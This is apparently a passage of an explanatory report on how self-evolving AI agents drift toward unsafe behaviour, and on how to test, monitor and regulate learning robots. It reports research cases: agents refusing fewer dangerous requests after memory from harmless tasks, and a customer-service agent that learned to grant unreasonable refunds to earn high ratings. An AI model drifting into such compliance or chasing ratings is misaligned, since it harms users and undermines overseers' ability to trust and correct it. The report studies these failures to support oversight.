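The reorganised agent refused less often because it made three separate attempts at each request and then combined them in a final step that tended to favour the most detailed answer. A refusal has little detail, so the final answer would usually be a refusal only if all three attempts refused. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse about 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully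 independent, but the calculation shows how a step that looks harmless can remove most refusals.

Safety fell gradually in two models that trained on their own tasks for 200 steps. It fell more suddenly in a simulated customer service job, where an agent with a memory behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds and then became much less safe by round 60. According to its logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then connected refunds with good ratings.

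The tool results are weaker evidence of drift because they have no earlier measurement for comparison. They show that agents write and adopt unsafe tools, but not that agents do so more over time. The unsafe rate for tools the agents made themselves ranged from 56% to 76% across eight models, with only 25 cases per model. In one model, asking the agents to check whether outside software was safe raised refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%. Much of the problem was therefore that nobody had told the agents to check.

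Other simple remedies helped less. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Emptying the memory would be more thorough, but the agent would lose what it had learned about coding.

When an agent's behaviour drifts, it is sometimes unclear whether the agent has lost a skill or changed its disposition. One computer-use agent stopped avoiding fraudulent web pages after training itself, a change Shao and colleagues describe as forgetting. But if the agent could still explain, when asked, why such a page was dangerous, it would have kept the knowledge and stopped acting on it. Teaching it to recognise the pages again would then not solve the problem.

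### Can harmless experience erode safety?

In April 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, examined agents whose weights stayed fixed and whose memories came only from harmless tasks. The argument that such memories can still make an agent less safe runs as follows:

1. The agent stores lessons from harmless tasks.
2. These lessons describe how to get things done, and rarely when to refuse.
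3. A dangerous request can resemble a harmless one, so the agent retrieves the same lessons for it.
4. Lessons about getting things done make the agent more likely to act.
5. Therefore, the agent carries out more dangerous requests, although nothing in its memory is harmful.

A household robot might learn from cooking to find the lighter, pick it up and light the burner. These steps are fine for cooking, but they would also help it carry out a request to set fire to something.

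To test this, the researchers measured how often agents did something unsafe on dangerous tasks, before and after giving them a fixed memory of past tasks. The first two tests in the table involve websites and the third a simulated household.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
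| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. A single rise of two or three points could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all 21 rates rose by chance.

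Memories also make a prompt longer, which can impair a model. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 37% to 51% with memories it collected as it worked, but only to 38% with the longer instructions. This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the memories' effect, because the extra instructions included clarifications and constraints that could have made the agents more careful. Retrieving more memories at once also made the agents less safe.

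Another objection is that some agents may have become more competent rather than more willing to attempt dangerous tasks. Annotators examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases in the household test, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce a properly formatted plan. Such an agent might have attempted the dangerous task before if it had known how to write the plan, so its disposition may not have changed even though it is now more dangerous.

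The longest experiment gives the weakest evidence that safety declines steadily. A Qwen3-32B agent reused its experience from harmless web tasks for over 800 steps, and its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%. This rise of about three points means about 20 more unsafe responses across the 657 cases used, and it is close to the 2.4-point rise the same model showed with a fixed memory of 812 tasks. In the shorter household runs, the unsafe rate climbed early and then levelled off. Having such a memory may therefore matter more than how long the agent keeps adding to it, though none of the models returned to its original level of safety.

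One remedy is to let the agent remember refusals too. When Zhao and colleagues added lessons from refusing harmful tasks to the agent's memory, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. This seems to happen through the same mechanism, with the agent now retrieving lessons about refusing for requests that only look dangerous.

### Drift without an attacker

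These experiments show that an agent can become less safe without anyone attacking it, but they took place in simulations and on benchmarks, so they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues describe keeping locally useful updates as a "possible mechanism" of drift from within, and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

To attribute a decline in safety to the agent's own evolution, researchers have to rule out other causes. All the experience the agent learns from must be harmless, because otherwise someone could have caused the decline by planting harmful material. Researchers must also repeat the same test cases with the same scoring, since a harder test could make the agent appear less safe. Chen and colleagues add that researchers need to know which updates the agent rejected and whether its standard for choosing updates changed.

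Zhao and colleagues' experiments meet the most important of these conditions, since the agents learned only from harmless tasks and faced fixed tests. Shao and colleagues' tests of coding strategies and workflow do too. The customer service agent is a less clear case, because its trouble began with an unreasonable customer. For another set of tests, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories by hand in which a bad habit had earned good feedback. Leading models often followed the habit, but such tests cannot show how often an agent would develop one on its own.

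### The claimed trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot evolve continuously, remain completely isolated from human correction and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time.

They write π* for the ideal distribution of outputs by human standards of safety, and Θₜ for the state of all the agents after round t. In an isolated society, the next state depends on π* only through the current one. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

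I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, here how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. Repeated photocopying is similar, in that a copy of a copy cannot regain detail from the original.

Wang and colleagues also explain that the information gets lost because, in each round, the agents train only on a finite sample of their own outputs. If a certain kind of refusal makes up one output in 1,000 and the sample contains 1,000 outputs, the chance that the sample will contain no such refusals is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Nothing in that round's training will then maintain the refusal. This is another case of catastrophic forgetting, except that here the agents' own outputs determine what the training data leaves out.

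The conclusion is stronger than the inequality allows, because the inequality rules out an increase in information but does not require a loss. Suppose isolated agents keep a locked set of human-approved refusals and replay it in every round. They receive nothing from outside, yet they lose none of the information in that set. The loss therefore comes from training only on fresh outputs, not from isolation alone, although replay might fail in practice and the agents might not act on the information they keep.

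Wang and colleagues also report failures on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in two closed systems. The closed systems are the more direct test of a claim about isolation, because Moltbook is open-ended.

A narrower version of the trilemma is easier to defend. An isolated system may be able to preserve its original standard, but it cannot detect that people have changed theirs.

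## Testing a system that keeps changing

When engineers test a hospital robot before delivery, they test one version of it. If the robot then learns from its work, the hospital will soon be using a version that nobody has tested. Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss this problem in their roadmap for the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems research programme. Engineers usually assume that they can state a system's requirements completely and precisely before it goes into use, and that those requirements will not change. Under existing standards, they move from requirements to design, implementation and testing before deployment. But the functions of a system with "evolving functionality" keep changing after testing.

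Drones are one of the roadmap's examples. Several aviation standards cover how to design and operate them safely, but Abeywickrama and colleagues found none that covered the machine-learning systems then in development for flying in uncertain conditions. They think this keeps promising designs out of use, and they call for "continuous certification at runtime". *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations. To make certification continuous, someone has to decide which checks are relevant and repeat them as the system changes.

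### What an old test still proves

Suppose that in January, testers step in front of the delivery robot 300 times and it brakes every time. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1% in those conditions. (After n tests without a failure, the corresponding limit is roughly 3/n.) In March, the robot receives an update. The January result supports the new version only if an argument like this one holds:

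1. In January, the robot braked reliably in the test conditions.
2. Its braking depends only on parts that have not changed since.
3. It still works in conditions like those of the test.
4. Therefore, it still brakes reliably.

A robot may have a separate controller that cuts the motors whenever a laser scanner detects something close by. If an update changed only the robot's map, it is easy to show that the braking parts are the same. But with the new map, the robot might carry a full load down a ramp, where it needs more distance to stop.

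If the policy itself decides when to brake, engineers have little reason to assume that an update to its weights left its braking unchanged. In the earlier example, training on paper cups was enough to make the robot drop metal trays. Memory can also have indirect effects, since an agent may retrieve a lesson it learned on a harmless task when it receives a dangerous request.

Engineers can therefore preserve the value of old tests by building the robot so that updates cannot affect its safety functions. Old results for anything an update can affect are only a baseline for comparing new ones.

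### A test regime step by step

A hospital and its supplier could test each update as follows:

1. Before the first shift, engineers store an exact copy of the approved software, including its memory. This is the *reference version*.
2. They write a set of *probes*, test cases that they can repeat to find out whether the system's responses have changed.
3. When someone proposes an update, or the robot generates one, they apply it to a copy. They run this copy and the reference version on the same probes, several times each.
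4. They score skill, safety and social conduct separately.
5. A person approves the update, sends it back for changes or rejects it. Working robots receive only approved updates.
6. If a problem appears later, the engineers return the robots to an earlier version.

Keeping the same reference version matters. Suppose the engineers compared each update only with the previous version, and accepted a loss of up to one percentage point because their tests could not reliably detect smaller losses. Twenty updates could then make the robot 20 points worse without any update failing the comparison.

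Engineers need repeated runs because many policies start each movement from random numbers, so a robot may pass a probe once and fail it the next time. But ten runs of one probe tell them less than one run each of ten different probes. If m is the number of runs per probe and r is the correlation between runs of the same probe, n probes are worth about

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent results. With 100 probes, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth only about 182 independent results.

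Separate scores prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a loss in another. Suppose an update changes the robot's scores like this:

| | Reference version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 80% | 95% |
| Safety | 98% | 90% |
| Social conduct | 85% | 85% |
| Average | 87.7% | 90.0% |

The average rises even though the robot now fails five times as many safety probes. A hospital would probably accept a small loss of skill for better manners, but it should set a minimum safety score that the robot must meet however much it improves elsewhere.

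The social score also needs human judges from the place where the robot works. Their standards can change while the robot stays the same, so last year's ratings are a poor comparison. The engineers should show the same people clips of both versions, in random order and without saying which is which.

### Approving updates and undoing them

An agent can suggest its own updates, but it should not make the final decision on them. In the formal model of Chen and colleagues, each candidate update has a score for how useful it seems and a separate condition for the evidence of safety and authorisation it needs. The system can then commit, revise, ignore or quarantine the update. An update that passes has met only the requirements someone built into the check. If nobody wrote a probe about closed wards, an update that makes the robot more willing to enter them could pass.

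Engineers can easily restore an earlier version of a system if they have stored the old weights. Undoing changes to memory is harder, especially when robots share it. If a robot has turned a note about one ward into a general rule and passed the rule on, deleting the note leaves the rule in place on every robot that received it.

Chen and colleagues point out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but to prove recovery, engineers have to check every place where the harmful influence could become active again. Their survey of 683 papers found little evidence about repairing the rules and skills later derived from a bad update, or about how agents behave once they resume learning. After a rollback, engineers should therefore run the probes immediately and again after the robot has been learning for a while. They should also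 record which updates each robot received and what it derived from them.

### Keeping probes out of memory

A robot that remembers its probes can pass them without being safe. Suppose testers use an orange dummy to represent a person lying on the floor. A learning robot might learn to stop for orange objects, which would improve its score but not help a patient in a white gown. The testers should therefore run the probes on a copy of the system and delete the copy afterwards, so that nothing from the test returns to the working robot. The copy has to contain the robot's current memory, because that memory may have made the robot less safe.

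Probes can also become less reliable when engineers use them to choose between updates. Suppose engineers try 20 updates, none of which makes any difference, on 100 probes that the robot passes 80% of the time. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of about 4 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores will be about 7 points too high on average. Engineers who release the update with the best score will wrongly believe they have improved the robot. They can avoid this by using one set of probes during development and another, which the developers never see, for approval.

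Even secret probes go out of date as the hospital changes. The testers could replace a fifth of them every three months with cases based on recent incidents and new equipment. They need to run the reference version on the new probes too. Otherwise, if the updated robot's score fell, they could not tell whether the robot had got worse or the probes had got harder.

### How many probes a small change requires

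In Zhao and colleagues' 800-step experiment, an agent's unsafe rate rose from about 52% to over 55%. Suppose a tester wants to detect a change from 52% to 55%, using one random sample of probes for the reference version and another for the updated version. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). The number of probes needed in each sample is approximately

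n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance, counting changes in either direction, and 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2496 + 0.2475) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,330

so the tester needs about 4,300 probes in each sample, or nearly 8,700 in all. Because the difference is squared, large changes are much easier to detect. For a rise from 52% to 62%, about 380 probes per sample would do. With 657 probes per sample, the number of cases in that experiment, the tester would detect the three-point rise only about 19% of the time.

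The tester can often reduce the number by giving both versions the same probes. Some probes are so easy that both versions pass, and others so hard that both fail. These reveal nothing about the difference between the versions, so only the probes on which the results differ matter. Let b be the share of probes that only the updated version fails, and c the share that only the reference version fails. The change in the failure rate is b − c, and the tester needs approximately

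n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

probes. If b is 5% and c is 2%, the failure rate has again risen by three points, but now about 610 probes are enough. Pairing helps only if the two versions tend to fail the same probes. If their results were unrelated, b + c would be about 50%, and the tester would again need more than 4,300.

### Why weekly tests need a different rule

Learning systems need repeated tests, and each test can raise a false alarm. If testers checked an unchanged robot every week at a 5% significance level, and the weekly results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. They could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, for a significance level of about 0.1% each. But to keep 80% power to detect the change from 52% to 55%, they would need about 9,500 probes per sample every week.

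Treating each week separately also wastes information, because several slightly bad weeks in a row are more worrying than one. A *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) detector adds up the evidence from week to week. If x is the number of failures this week, the detector calculates

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The tester sets k between the normal number of failures and the number that would be worrying. Ordinary weeks then reduce the sum, and it can never fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not delay a later alarm.

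Suppose testers give the robot 100 safety probes each week, drawn at random from a large collection, and it normally fails 10. They want to detect a rise to 14 failures, so they set k to 12. They also set h to 10.

| Week | Failures | Failures minus 12 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | +3 | 4 |
| 6 | 14 | +2 | 6 |
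| 7 | 13 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 16 | +4 | 11 (alarm) |

No single week in the table looks alarming. The number of failures varies by about 3 from week to week by chance, so a tester who reacted only to counts three times that far above normal would ignore anything below 19. The CUSUM detector responds in week 8 because failures have stayed slightly too high since week 4.

A higher limit h would cause fewer false alarms but delay the real ones. With these settings, if a robot began to fail 14 probes a week, the sum would grow by 2 a week on average, and the alarm would typically come after about six weeks. If its failures rose only to 11, the sum would keep returning to zero and might not reach the limit for years. The testers therefore have to decide in advance the smallest change they want to detect. They also need a good estimate of the normal rate, since a detector set for 10 failures a week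 will raise frequent alarms if the true rate was 12 all along.

### Checking rules while the robot works

Probes sample the robot's behaviour at intervals. *Runtime verification*, also called runtime monitoring, instead checks the robot's behaviour against written rules while it works. Suppose the rule is that whenever a person is less than a metre away, the robot's speed must be at most 0.3 metres per second:

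always (distance < 1 → speed ≤ 0.3)

A small program receives each new measurement of distance and speed. If the measurements are 0.8 metres and 0.5 metres per second, the robot has broken the rule, and the program can stop it or switch it to a safe mode. An OOD detector, by contrast, would respond to an unusual input even if the robot were obeying every rule.

Some rules are easier to monitor than others. A single violation shows that a system has broken an "always" rule, but no finite period of good behaviour can prove that it will always comply. If the rule is that a robot must eventually deliver the medicine, a monitor can confirm compliance once the medicine arrives, but it can't report a failure before then because the robot might still deliver it. With a deadline of 20 minutes, the monitor can report a failure when the time runs out.

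Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that runtime monitoring is less exhaustive than a design-stage proof but can handle more complex and realistic systems, and they recommend combining methods. Monitoring also suits learning robots because it does not depend on how the policy chose an action. A speed rule, for example, still applies after every update, provided that updates cannot change the monitor or its sensors.

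The rule may still rest on assumptions that become false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people operate machines less cautiously as they get used to them, for example by cutting corners or passing closer to obstacles. People who work near a robot may become less careful too. Engineers may have chosen the one-metre distance because people in early tests rarely stepped into the robot's path at close range. If staff begin to do so after six months, the robot can obey the rule and still hit someone. A second monitor could count these close encounters and warn the engineers when the assumption no longer holds.

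Researchers who study self-adaptive software use the term *perpetual assurances* for a broader version of this idea, in which people and software keep producing evidence throughout the system's life that it meets its requirements. Suppose 95% of medicine deliveries must arrive within ten minutes, and a delivery is late only when the robot waits too long for a lift. If long waits affect 3% of trips in January and 8% by June, on-time deliveries fall from 97% to 92%. The robot's software could recalculate this figure each day and look for another route before it dropped below 95%. Engineers would still have to check whether lifts remained the only common cause of delay.

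### Requirements that a monitor cannot check

A monitor needs a way to decide whether a result is right, which software testers call an *oracle*. A clock is enough to check a delivery deadline. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) lists the design of suitable oracles among the unresolved problems of runtime verification. It also recommends monitoring for systems that adapt in use, so monitors can be hardest to write for the systems that most need them.

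If engineers define "enough room" as 80 centimetres, a monitor can confirm that the robot kept that distance but not that people found it sufficient. Similarly, a monitor for SLEEC rules can confirm that the robot called for help within four minutes, but people have to judge whether the rule adequately respects the user's autonomy.

A rule can also be clear but capture only part of what people want. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated car in a crowded market square where people wander across the road. Waiting until the way is completely clear is safest, but the car may do better by creeping forward. A monitor that checked only for collisions would not flag a car that waited indefinitely.

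Abeywickrama and colleagues add that people's trust can change even if a system operates safely, and that engineers may then have to change the specification. A monitor that checks the old specification will not reveal that it needs changing. The hospital could give each social rule an expiry date, after which staff and patients have to confirm or revise it. Before then, it could record complaints and how often people step back from the robot. These records would be a reason to review the rule sooner, but a lack of complaints would not show that the rule was still right.

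### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main technical duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, either because of what people use them for or because they form part of certain regulated products. These systems must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after its release, changes to it do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The online text predates amendments to the article that the EU adopted in July 2026.

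The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, treats a high-risk system as new if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a new operating system, may affect its compliance. Changes the system makes as it learns are exempt only if someone assessed them beforehand. A provider could therefore document that a setting will vary between 0.2 and 0.6, test that range and let the system adjust the setting within it. A system that gradually develops a behaviour nobody predicted would fall outside the exemption, but the provider has to notice the behaviour before anyone can reassess the system.

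The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design alone, even if an update would make it safer. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

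Learning systems can also create *feedback loops*, in which their outputs influence their later inputs. If the delivery robot avoids a ward where people once complained, it will collect no evidence that they have since changed their minds. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 of the Act requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. The Digital Omnibus also lets a wider group of providers and users process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, and it mentions feedback loops as a particular reason for doing so.

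### The EU Machinery Regulation

A delivery robot with motors and moving parts is also a machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. It explicitly covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Its requirements for them include the following:

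- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
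- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to keep evidence of changes to its software. These records would help engineers work out which version was running when something went wrong. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess any safety component that has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

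The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that retrains itself every night surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a robot with fixed weights that keeps notes about its work does. The Regulation also requires self-evolving machines, "where relevant", to respond to people "adequately and appropriately" through words, gestures or facial expressions. This is a sensible aim, but what counts as appropriate depends on local norms, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one test for the whole EU.

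Under this Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain physical or technical protections, such as a guard or measures to keep the machine stable. A robot that slowly becomes ruder would almost certainly not meet this definition. Even a robot that drives closer to people might not meet it, if engineers could solve the problem by retraining the robot. The general safety requirements would still apply.

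The Digital Omnibus also means that most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect a list of the Act's provisions that includes its technical requirements, quality management and monitoring after sale, but not Article 43, which contains the exception for predetermined learning. A manufacturer of delivery robots may therefore be unable to rely on that exception for its updates.

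### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, takes a similar approach to changes that a manufacturer can plan. Manufacturers generally need to submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. They can avoid doing so each time by including a *predetermined change control plan* in the original application. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

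According to the FDA's summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

If the FDA regulated the child's powered wheelchair as an AI-enabled device, a plan for it might allow the chair's share of the steering, k, to vary between 0.2 and 0.6. The plan could specify the driving tests each new setting has to pass, and discuss the risks of helping the child too little or too much. If engineers later wanted the chair to climb kerbs by itself, they would need another application, because that would be a new function with new risks.

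The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules apply together to a device that keeps learning after its release, and in particular when such a device needs a new assessment.

### Freezing the system or limiting its updates

If a manufacturer freezes a system, its old tests remain valid for longer and engineers always know which version they have. This is a strong advantage in a large fleet of robots, because a thousand robots that learn separately become a thousand versions, and testing each with 600 probes would take 600,000 runs. Freezing also prevents a robot from learning a dangerous lesson from harmless work.

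But the hospital and its patients will change even if the robot does not. A wheelchair that suits a child at four can hold the same child back at seven, and a delivery robot that always behaves the same way may come to seem rude as people's expectations change. The manufacturer may also discover a fault, in which case leaving the system unchanged would be more dangerous than updating it.

Narrow limits on updates can preserve much of the benefit of testing. If k is the only setting that can change, engineers can test the chair at values from 0.20 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05, which takes nine rounds of tests. They have to assume that the chair's behaviour doesn't change abruptly between these values, which is plausible because k only mixes two steering commands. They can also limit how fast k changes, for example to 0.05 a month without a therapist's approval, so that one bad week has little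 effect.

This approach soon becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. Six settings with nine values each have 9⁶, or 531,441, combinations, and a policy network has millions or billions of weights. Limiting how far the weights may move does not help much, because engineers cannot predict from the size of a change how it will affect the robot's behaviour. They have to test each new set of weights as a separate version before release.

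The delivery robot could therefore have different rules for updating different parts. The emergency brake and the speed limit near people should stay frozen unless engineers replace and retest them. The robot can update its estimates of lift waiting times freely, because a mistake there causes a delay of only a few minutes. The manufacturer can collect experience from the whole fleet, retrain the policy centrally and test one new version for all the robots, so that no robot changes its own weights on a ward.

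Corridor manners are the hardest part, because the right behaviour may differ from ward to ward and nobody can list every local norm beforehand. The manufacturer could run the same safety probes on several ways of passing people, such as rolling on slowly or stopping against the wall, and let each ward choose from those that pass. If staff wanted another behaviour, such as having the robot wait in a side room during shift changes, the manufacturer would have to develop and test it first.

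All of this takes staff, probes and time. A small hospital whose supplier cannot provide them is probably better off with a robot whose model is frozen and that has limited duties. The hospital should still ask the people on each ward, perhaps once a year, whether the robot's behaviour suits them.
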